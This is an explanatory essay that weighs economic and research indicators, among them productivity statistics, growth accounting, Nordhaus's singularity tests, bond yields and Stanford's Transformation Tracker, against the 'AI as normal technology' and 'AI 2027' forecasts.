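# Observable signs that AI is departing from the course of a normal technology

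## Gradual diffusion, discontinuous transition and what makes a sign informative

Researchers disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. Some expect it to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while firms learn to use it and rebuild their work around it. Others expect a discontinuous transition, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI and then transforms the economy within years. The two views have different implications for things people can measure along the way, such as productivity, the share of work that AI does, or the pace of research. Which measurements could distinguish between the views, and how early, depends on what each side expects.

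### The two expectations

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, is the standard statement of the case for gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put the transformative effects of AI "on the timescale of decades". They call a technology normal if its effects, however transformative, arrive gradually through adoption and institutional change, as those of electricity and the internet did. The phrase is partly a recommendation as well as a forecast, because they think people will stay in control of AI in part by choosing to.

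Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on dividing technical change into four stages. In invention, somebody finds a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Innovation turns the method into a product. In early adoption, individuals and firms try the product. In adaptation, organisations, business models and laws change to suit it. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that diffusion determines the pace of the whole process.

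Narayanan illustrated the point with the electric factory in a July 2026 conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In a steam-powered factory, gears and belts carried power from one massive engine through the building. Owners first replaced the steam boiler with an electric generator and changed nothing else, which did not work. Success took 40 years and came when firms realised they could send electricity wherever they wanted it, and rearranged the whole building around the assembly line. The change also involved new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws. Narayanan judged that this stage had not really begun for AI by mid-2026, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI tools early.

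Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI would not itself cure slow adaptation, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. A new medicine, for example, needs clinical trials, often with thousands of people and over 10 to 15 years, and no improvement in software design removes that wait. So their forecast does not require AI progress to stall. When OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged, which they found strange. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

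The best-known account of a discontinuous transition, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), appeared two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*. It is a dated scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI chiefly to speed up its own AI research. The scenario expresses this speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress, with more computing power supplying the other half. A multiplier of 1.5 would therefore speed up AI progress as a whole by about a quarter. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. By March 2027 OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer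 at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is still only 4 because programming is one of several inputs to research. It rises more steeply later because, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, superhuman coding agents speed up research enough for AI to take over the whole research cycle.

For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They projected faster progress than those trends only from 2027, when AI's contribution to AI research starts to compound in their scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach that level, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

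Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps later wrote together, is the best guide to where they disagree. It centers on strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting on the job, but faster and cheaper. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. While AI can do only some tasks, people who lose one task to it can usually switch to another, and when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch is long. Both camps also accept that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their framework would then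 have failed or stopped being useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the three *AI 2027* authors about whether strong AGI is near and whether a laboratory can build it. The three gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 in that statement, and they expect the decisive step to follow from automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit its pace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, illustrates the difference with two older systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of play against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for some 20 years but, when the piece appeared, still did not serve the public on freeways or in snow, because each version had to be proven in field trials. The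 feedback can run at great speed inside a data centre if AI research is more like chess, but not if it is more like driving.

### What would count as a departure

AI would depart from the course of a normal technology if it caused a discontinuous transition, a break from past trends in which it raises the pace of research or economic growth severalfold within a few years. Large effects alone do not show such a break, because both camps expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. An occupation in upheaval or an enormously valuable AI company is therefore compatible with AI being a normal technology.

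That definition includes two possible breaks, one in research and one in growth. It leaves out a third, in which decisions pass from people to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control, and that more and more human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. In *AI 2027*, according to *Lab vs. Life*, people quickly yield to the temptation to give AI more autonomy.

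These breaks need not happen at the same time. In his keynote, Narayanan argued that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement (each generation of AI systems helping to improve the next) in the lab without putting people out of work, because trials, regulation and reorganisation would still take time. He also argued that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement, as people gradually clear the obstacles to using them. Decisions could also shift from people to AI in a slow-growing economy, because managers can hand them to a system that is no better than the staff it replaces.

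Security harms are another case. Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that he accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but rejected their account of risk. They granted that the two accounts rest on different arguments. An employer has to reorganise before it benefits from AI, whereas an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Cyberattacks could therefore worsen abruptly in a year of average growth.

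Kokotajlo and colleagues would reply that these separations are temporary, because the other changes follow once research accelerates enough. I think this reply is fair, given their premises.

On this view, a sign of one break is early evidence of the others. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is evidence of little beyond that break, though they grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

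### From capability to national statistics

Several steps separate a more capable AI model from a richer country, and each is measured differently. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair the four stages with four kinds of evidence and list what slows each stage. The table follows his pairing but splits the last stage in two, because firms can reorganise well before the change shows in national figures.

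| Link | Example from software | Measurement | What slows it | Timing relative to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A language model | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas | Leads |
| Product | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI | Products must be reliable as well as capable | Leads |
| Use | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys of people and firms | Learning takes time; safety demands caution | Leads |
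| Reorganised work | Each team has software made for it | Data on jobs, tasks and firms | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly | Leads slightly or coincides |
| National statistics | Output per hour rises across the economy | Productivity and growth figures | All of the above, plus the time to compile data | Coincides or lags |

A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it, so which label fits a measure depends on the change. Benchmark scores lead economic growth but lag a speedup in AI research, because a model's scores reflect research already done. The work that AI does inside AI companies would change before the scores do. Narayanan uses the term differently when he calls software engineering a good leading indicator. He means that this occupation adopted AI before others and may show what they can expect.

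Early measures can be misleading because much can happen between them and the outcome. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, and to a gain in labour productivity (economic output per hour worked) of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity range is a quarter of the hours range at both ends, which implies that an hour of work with AI yields about 25% more than an hour without it. The adoption figure alone would give a very different impression from the productivity figure. These figures are old by the standards of the field, but other early measures can also suggest a much larger effect than the one that follows.

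The two camps also describe the chain differently. *Lab vs. Life* describes the normal view as a loop in which products improve through use, so invention has to wait for adoption. *AI 2027* describes a much shorter loop at the top of the chain, in which better AI does better AI research inside one company, without waiting for customers. The company in the scenario withholds its best model from the public while using it for research. If that loop is real, it could speed up while measurements further down the chain look unremarkable.

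### How much an observation can show

Even an early sign may be useless for choosing between the views if both predict it. The usual measure of how well an observation distinguishes them is the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an observer gives a discontinuous transition a 20% chance and normal technology the other 80%. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Now something happens that had a probability of 0.9 if a discontinuous transition is coming and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, the new odds are about 0.28, and the belief rises from 20% to about 22%. Take instead an event with a probability of 0.5 under the first view and 0.05 under the second. The ratio is 10, the odds become 2.5, and the belief jumps to about 71%.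 (The numbers are invented for the example.)

On the discontinuous view, the first event was nearly certain and the second had about a 50% chance, yet the second is far stronger evidence for that view because it was unlikely on the normal view. A forecaster who says events are unfolding as predicted has therefore shown little until we know what the other side predicted. For instance, both camps expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so that result would do little to favor either view.

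The absence of a sign is also informative, and it may change belief considerably even when the sign's appearance would barely change it. If the first event does not happen, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2, and belief in a discontinuous transition falls from 20% to about 11%. If the second does not happen, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, and belief falls to about 12%.

Weak signs can add up, but only slowly. About 20 observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 equal one with a ratio of 10, and the ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each view. Twenty benchmark records set by the same few models are far from independent.

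This is awkward to apply to the actual dispute because Narayanan and Kapoor declined to attach probabilities to their forecasts, although they did try to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. In a 2024 essay, they had argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since there is no suitable set of past cases to count and no dependable theory to calculate from. Readers should distrust the 20% in the example for similar reasons. The ratio is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection, because one can often judge that an event would surprise one camp much more than the other without giving an exact probability for either.

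Two assumptions in the arithmetic are more questionable. The first is that the two views are the only possibilities, when the world might follow a course that neither camp described. The second is that the observation itself is settled, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

Signs with high likelihood ratios tend to appear late. National output growing at several times its usual rate would very strongly favour a discontinuous transition over gradual diffusion, but the transition would be under way by the time statisticians reported it. New benchmark records appear early but do little to distinguish the two. A severalfold rise in the pace of AI research might appear earlier than the output growth and be more informative than benchmark records, provided that outsiders could measure it. It would still be most direct as evidence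 about research, and an observer who shared Narayanan's doubts would want to see whether economic growth followed.

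## What growth theory says a break would look like

Economists explain a country's growth by working out how much of it comes from more capital (machines, buildings, software), how much from more work, and how much from neither. The method is called growth accounting and uses one equation:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The weight α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that measured growth in capital and labour does not explain. Suppose α is 0.4, capital grows by 3% a year and hours worked grow by 1%. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points to output growth and labour contributes 0.6. If output grows by 3%, the remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

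A country builds its capital out of its output, so over long periods the two grow at about the same rate. With constant labour, the equation reduces to long-run growth = TFP growth / (1 − α). At TFP growth of 1.2% and a capital share of 40%, output grows by 2% a year. With the same TFP growth, it grows by 6% at a capital share of 80% and by 24% at 95%. An economy that needs little labour can therefore grow very fast even if new ideas arrive no faster than before.

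### When capital can replace labour

Whether the capital share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1.25% more capital for each hour of work, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital's share of their spending goes up. If they use only 0.8% more, the elasticity is 0.8 and capital's share goes down. At an elasticity of one, the share stays the same.

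Suppose capital receives 40% of income in an economy with competitive markets, and effective capital per worker (counting better machines as more machines) rises tenfold. Capital's share rises to about 51% if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is a constant 1.25, and falls to about 27% if it is a constant 0.8.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out where each case leads. In his model, labour and information capital (such as computers and software) produce a single good, which people can consume or invest. When the elasticity is above one, the capital share tends to one and output becomes proportional to effective capital. Growth then follows this equation:

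growth of output = h + s × (output / capital)

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital and s is the fraction of output invested. The output from each unit of capital rises at rate h, so the second term keeps growing and the growth rate rises without limit. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, h at 10% and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year even though workers received a vanishing share of income, so average wages could boom during such a break.

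Some workers could still lose badly. If computers can do everything a group of workers does, that group's pay falls in step with the price of computing. Nordhaus gives the example of nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who were paid well to add columns of figures at great speed until mechanical calculators arrived.

If the elasticity is below one, growth in output per person falls towards zero in Nordhaus's model, however fast computers improve. Computing becomes so cheap that hardly any income goes to those who own it, and nearly all the cost of production comes from the work people still have to do. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, such as clinical trials that better software cannot shorten, hold growth back in a similar way.

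Consumer spending can also slow growth. If people spend a shrinking share of their budgets on whatever gets cheaper fastest, slowly improving services come to dominate the economy, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across dozens of categories of American consumption, using data going back to 1929. Spending had shifted slightly away from the categories whose prices fell fastest, but this lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

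Past elasticities may be a poor guide to AI. Nordhaus notes that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft's crew is cut from two pilots to one, and becomes infinite when the crew is cut to none. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, but a machine that supplies the intelligence would replace it. The usual reply is that innovation keeps creating new tasks in which people have the advantage, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Nordhaus answered that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than innovation creates them, though he called this highly speculative. Strong AGI, as the two camps define it, could also learn most of the new tasks.

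### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from this theory and applied them to American data up to about 2015. He defined the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. He published the paper in a journal in 2021, but the results below come from the 2017 draft.

| Test | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Otherwise scarce labour holds growth back | Ambiguous |
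| Productivity growth is rising | Output accelerates while hours worked do not | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| The capital share is rising | Capital takes over production | Positive, but about a century from the singularity |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Information capital accumulates faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
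| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | The fastest-improving capital crowds out the rest | Positive, but over a century from the singularity |
| Productivity is surging outside the IT industries | Unrecorded improvements in computers would appear as unexplained gains in the firms that use them | Negative |

The elasticity matters most, but economists cannot estimate it precisely. Estimates that Nordhaus reviewed range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technical change favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias. The data therefore support either acceleration or stagnation, depending on whether technical change is assumed to be biased, and they cannot show which assumption is right.

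The capital share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year when the capital share passed 80%. Extending the recent trend, he projected that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He called the projection primitive and warned that housing and measurement problems might explain part of the rise in the capital share.

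The sixth test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of what technology contributes. If computers improve faster than statisticians record, airlines that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, and their TFP growth would jump. Nordhaus found TFP growth of 8% a year in computers and electronics but no general acceleration in other industries.

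This test cannot detect unrecorded improvements in products that consumers buy directly, such as phones. Nordhaus dismissed these as too small to matter. Consumer purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. He wrote that if official figures understated productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate overall productivity growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which is too small to hide a singularity but equals a quarter of the TFP growth he reported for 2000–2014.

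Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", and the evidence supports him for the years he studied. His projected dates are much weaker because they assume that the capital share rises in a straight line. In his own model, the share rises faster as capital accumulates faster, so a share that seems a century away from 80% could reach it much sooner.

### Whether capital should rise or fall relative to output

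Brynjolfsson and other economists at Stanford update the list in *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They keep the tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. They drop the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because nobody produces timely, reliable estimates of either. They also drop the capital-to-output ratio because they think it should eventually fall, whereas Nordhaus expects it to rise.

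The Stanford team accepts that the ratio of capital to output might rise at first, as firms accumulate some kinds of capital before automation is extensive enough to raise output much. But once capital accumulation drives growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more output.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side counts capital. Nordhaus uses efficiency units, so a computer that is twice as good counts as twice as much capital. In his model, the ratio of capital to output, measured this way, rises while labour still matters, then levels off as output becomes proportional to effective capital. If one counts capital by what it cost to build, his growth equation implies that output per unit of capital keeps rising at rate h, so the ratio falls. The Stanford prediction about the final stage is therefore consistent with Nordhaus's mathematics.

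The team was right to drop the ratio, because it is ambiguous. A rise could mean the start of a break, or just that companies built data centres too early. A fall could mean that a break is well advanced, or that investment is weak.

The Stanford economists added a measure, the network-adjusted private capital share, that might show a break earlier than the national capital share. They trace spending on a product through its whole supply chain and calculate how much ends up with owners of capital. At 100%, the industry that makes the product and its suppliers could reproduce themselves without human labour. One industry, such as electronics, might approach that point while most of the economy still depended on workers.

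### From modest gains to explosive growth

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the share of GDP that comes from affected tasks by the average cost saving on those tasks. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose AI affects tasks that produce 5% of GDP and makes them 15% cheaper. TFP then rises by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% in total, or less than 0.08 percentage points a year over ten years. GDP can rise by more than TFP, since higher productivity also encourages investment. Acemoglu's own estimate, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, is that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, or about 0.11 to 0.16 points a year.

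The formula forecasts faster growth only if AI affects a larger share of the economy or cuts costs by more. For example, AI would add half a percentage point a year to TFP growth for a decade if it cut costs by 20% on tasks that produce a quarter of GDP. But the formula is only an approximation for small changes. When savings are large, firms and consumers change how much they spend on each task, and the outcome again depends on elasticities of substitution.

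The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research. It argues that productivity growth could double if research merely came to rely more on computing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a larger estimate by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, in which long-run growth would be three to eight times higher if capital had as large a share in all research as it has in computer vision. This estimate extrapolates from one unusual field, but it shows how much Acemoglu's result depends on treating AI as a way to do existing work more cheaply.

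The usual thresholds are easier to compare as doubling times, the years an economy needs to double its output. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. The table starts from 2%, roughly the average yearly growth of American productivity since 1947. (American GDP has grown by about 3% a year, partly because people worked more hours in total.)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What it represents |
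|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Roughly past American productivity growth |
| About 2.1% | 33 years | The same plus Acemoglu's estimate |
| 2.5% | 28 years | An extra half point |
| 4% to 6% | 18 to 12 years | World growth that most European economists in a 2023 survey expected from AI over the next decade |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's mark for a singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |

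Chow and colleagues report that 64% of survey respondents chose the range of 4% to 6%, and many of them added that they expected a smaller rise. The researcher Tom Davidson chose the 30% mark because it is about ten times recent world growth.

Growth could break from its past course well before it reached either of the last two marks. If annual growth rose from 2% to 8% within a few years, the doubling time would fall from 35 years to nine. That fourfold rise would already be a discontinuous transition, so an observer who waited for 30% would recognise it very late.

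### Interest rates as an early sign

Growth figures describe the past, whereas bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise now. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save. In the simplest case the argument fits in one equation, an extension of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

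real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and everyone becomes certain that growth will go from 2% to 11%, the real interest rate over the period of faster growth rises by nine percentage points. The rise is smaller if people think such growth is possible but not certain. Expecting either prosperity or extinction pushes the rate up, so we could not tell from a high rate which one investors expect.

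Chow and colleagues also checked whether real interest rates track growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. The bond comparison covers few independent periods, as they acknowledge, and none of explosive growth. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

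Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulated. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his own growth model, where each unit of capital produces more every year and should therefore earn a higher return. The Stanford team expects rates to rise, both for that reason and because people will save less.

A more serious objection is that even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates depends on who gains and who saves. The simple equation treats everyone as one average person, but the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Wealth shifts towards people who hold risky assets such as shares. Bond buyers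 who depend on wages may expect to become poorer, and so save more. Yet in an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as households compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives.

The effect of expected growth on interest rates also depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that do not exist today, such as cures for ageing, people might save to afford them. Expected growth would then raise rates less, or not at all.

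The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examined yields on American government bonds, the returns those bonds pay, around 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The simple argument predicts that yields will rise if investors take news of AI progress as a sign of faster growth or of extinction. Instead, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

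Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. There was no significant change around the other 13. Random timing seems unlikely to explain the declines, though one of the tests lost significance over the longer window, and 30 releases is a small sample.

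With γ set at 2, the simple equation implies, strangely, that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the implied fall in expected growth is almost 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi think the assumptions behind these figures are implausible and consider other explanations. Bond buyers may expect to lose from AI, as in Maresca's later model. Rich households may save much of their gains from AI and put the money into bonds. Investors may also think that growth would make American government debt safer, though the price of insurance against a government default showed no clear pattern. Because their data can't distinguish among these explanations, the study is good evidence that investors react to AI but weak evidence about what they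 expect it to do.

Many other things move interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, while a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policy were pushing down the natural rate, the real rate towards which the economy tends in the long run. In 2026 a Reuters columnist attributed part of a jump in yields to an oil shock and its effect on inflation, but thought AI investment was perhaps the bigger influence. Large technology companies had issued more than $300 billion in bonds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likened the effect to that of increasing the supply of long-term government debt by more than 10%.

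AI spending can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies must borrow to build data centres whether or not the technology turns out to be normal. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates, beyond what borrowing and fiscal policy could explain, would be much harder to reconcile with gradual diffusion. Low rates are less informative, since Maresca's model produces them alongside growth of 11%.

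## What official productivity and growth statistics show

Official statistics through the third quarter of 2026 showed no break from past US growth patterns. Real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes that the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter itself. A separate estimate that adds up incomes instead of spending gave an annual rate of 4.4%.

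A single quarter's economic growth rate proves little because the rate varies so much. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cited a running estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

Labour productivity is steadier over long periods. The table uses figures from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release on American businesses outside farming.

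| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but no faster than its average since 1947. The best recent year was 2024, and growth has slowed since, even though AI models have improved a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. BLS calculated that figure before BEA raised its estimate of output, so BLS is likely to revise it upward on 8 December 2026.

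Total factor productivity (TFP) growth takes longer to estimate because statisticians must first measure the capital stock. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no break from recent levels of TFP growth.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford lab's Transformation Tracker checks twelve U.S. data series that growth theory links to an AI-driven break from past trends. The lab defines transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

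For each series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It also models how long departures from the trend tend to last, since one good year often follows another. It then simulates a large number of possible paths for the years after 2019. Before simulating each path, it generates an artificial history and fits the trend again, so the range of outcomes also reflects uncertainty about the trend. Shares cannot fall below zero or exceed 100%, so the lab first converts a share p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no limits.

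The lab then compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and a value between the 20th and 80th is neutral. Mild evidence starts at the 80th percentile and strong evidence at the 95th. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Series |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector; growth in energy consumption |
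| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of private fixed assets other than housing |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation, although six of the twelve ratings were positive. The series are far from independent, and three of the six positive ones measure information capital in overlapping ways. The six positive ratings are therefore weaker evidence of change than they would be if the series varied independently. In that case, if nothing had changed since 2010, chance would produce 2.4 positive ratings on average, and six or more only about 2% of the time.

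Ratings near a cut-off can also change for small reasons. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the real interest rate "neutral" in June and "mild" in July, though its comment in both months was that rates were elevated but not decisively unusual. The series uses yields on inflation-protected government bonds, which also respond to central bank policy. By late November, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in response to inflation, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

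### Why the two strong ratings reveal little about AI

The simulations hold the lab's fitted trend flat at its 2010 value instead of continuing it, so a series can get a strong rating by rising after 2010 at the same pace as before.

Suppose a share rises by half a percentage point every year and stands at 35% in 2010. By 2026 it reaches 43%, but the simulated range still centres on 35%. If the share rarely strays more than two points from its trend, 43% is far outside the range and the rating is strong, even though growth has not accelerated. By the same standard, the share would already have looked unusual in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared.

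Both strong series continue their historical upward trends, as the lab notes, and the capital share was already rising in Nordhaus's data, which end around 2015. The lab chose the flat line because it wants to count a persistent trend as evidence. That is reasonable for someone who thinks automation has been building up for decades, but extending the old trend and testing whether each series has risen above it would be a more useful way to find out whether modern AI has changed the economy's course.

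Using a flat line as the baseline also makes the test stricter for series that were falling. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that information-processing equipment fell as a share of business equipment from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered to levels last seen in the early 2000s. This recovery would look more striking against a continued decline than against a flat line, but it only returns the share to its level after the dot-com boom.

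More recent data on labour's share of income also need careful interpretation. The BLS reports that workers received 53.0% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Labour's share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. Over the previous year, pay per hour rose by 4.5%, productivity by 2.1% and the prices of what businesses produced by 4.1%. Productivity grew at about its usual rate, while pay barely kept up with prices. Automation could cause this pattern, but so could an oil shock or wider profit margins. Those two explanations are more plausible than usual because business prices had risen at an annual rate of 7% in the second quarter.

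### AI, the business cycle or data centres

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, made the best-known case that AI had begun to raise national productivity. He estimated that productivity rose by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated that GDP was growing at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter. Higher output from fewer workers than previously estimated meant higher productivity. Brynjolfsson concluded that firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

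Later data weakened his case. GDP growth in the fourth quarter turned out to be 0.2%. BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.3% for 2025 as a whole, or 2.4% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Both figures are well above the past decade's average, but productivity grew faster in 2024, when fewer firms used AI and the models were much weaker.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, pointed to the information and communication technology sector, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He took this as a sign that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". According to Fortune, he attributed earlier job cuts in the sector to overhiring in the pandemic. His evidence is more specific than a national average, but the sector also sells the computing power used for AI, so its output per worker could rise because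 customers rent more machines.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, favours a business-cycle explanation for the recent productivity growth. Firms hired heavily in 2022, and output per hour fell because production did not keep pace. Productivity then recovered as production caught up with the larger workforce. In spring 2026, the lab described the result as steady but unspectacular growth. This explanation fits the timing better than Brynjolfsson's, because a rebound should be strongest early and then fade.

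Studies of individual firms find gains from AI. Aldasoro and colleagues examined more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and estimated that adopting AI gives labour productivity a one-time boost of about 4% in the short run, according to State Street, an asset manager. If firms producing half of national output adopted AI over five years, national labour productivity would rise by 2% in total, adding 0.4 percentage points to annual growth during that period. The gains were concentrated among medium and large firms that also invested in software, data and training, so they may not extend to every adopter.

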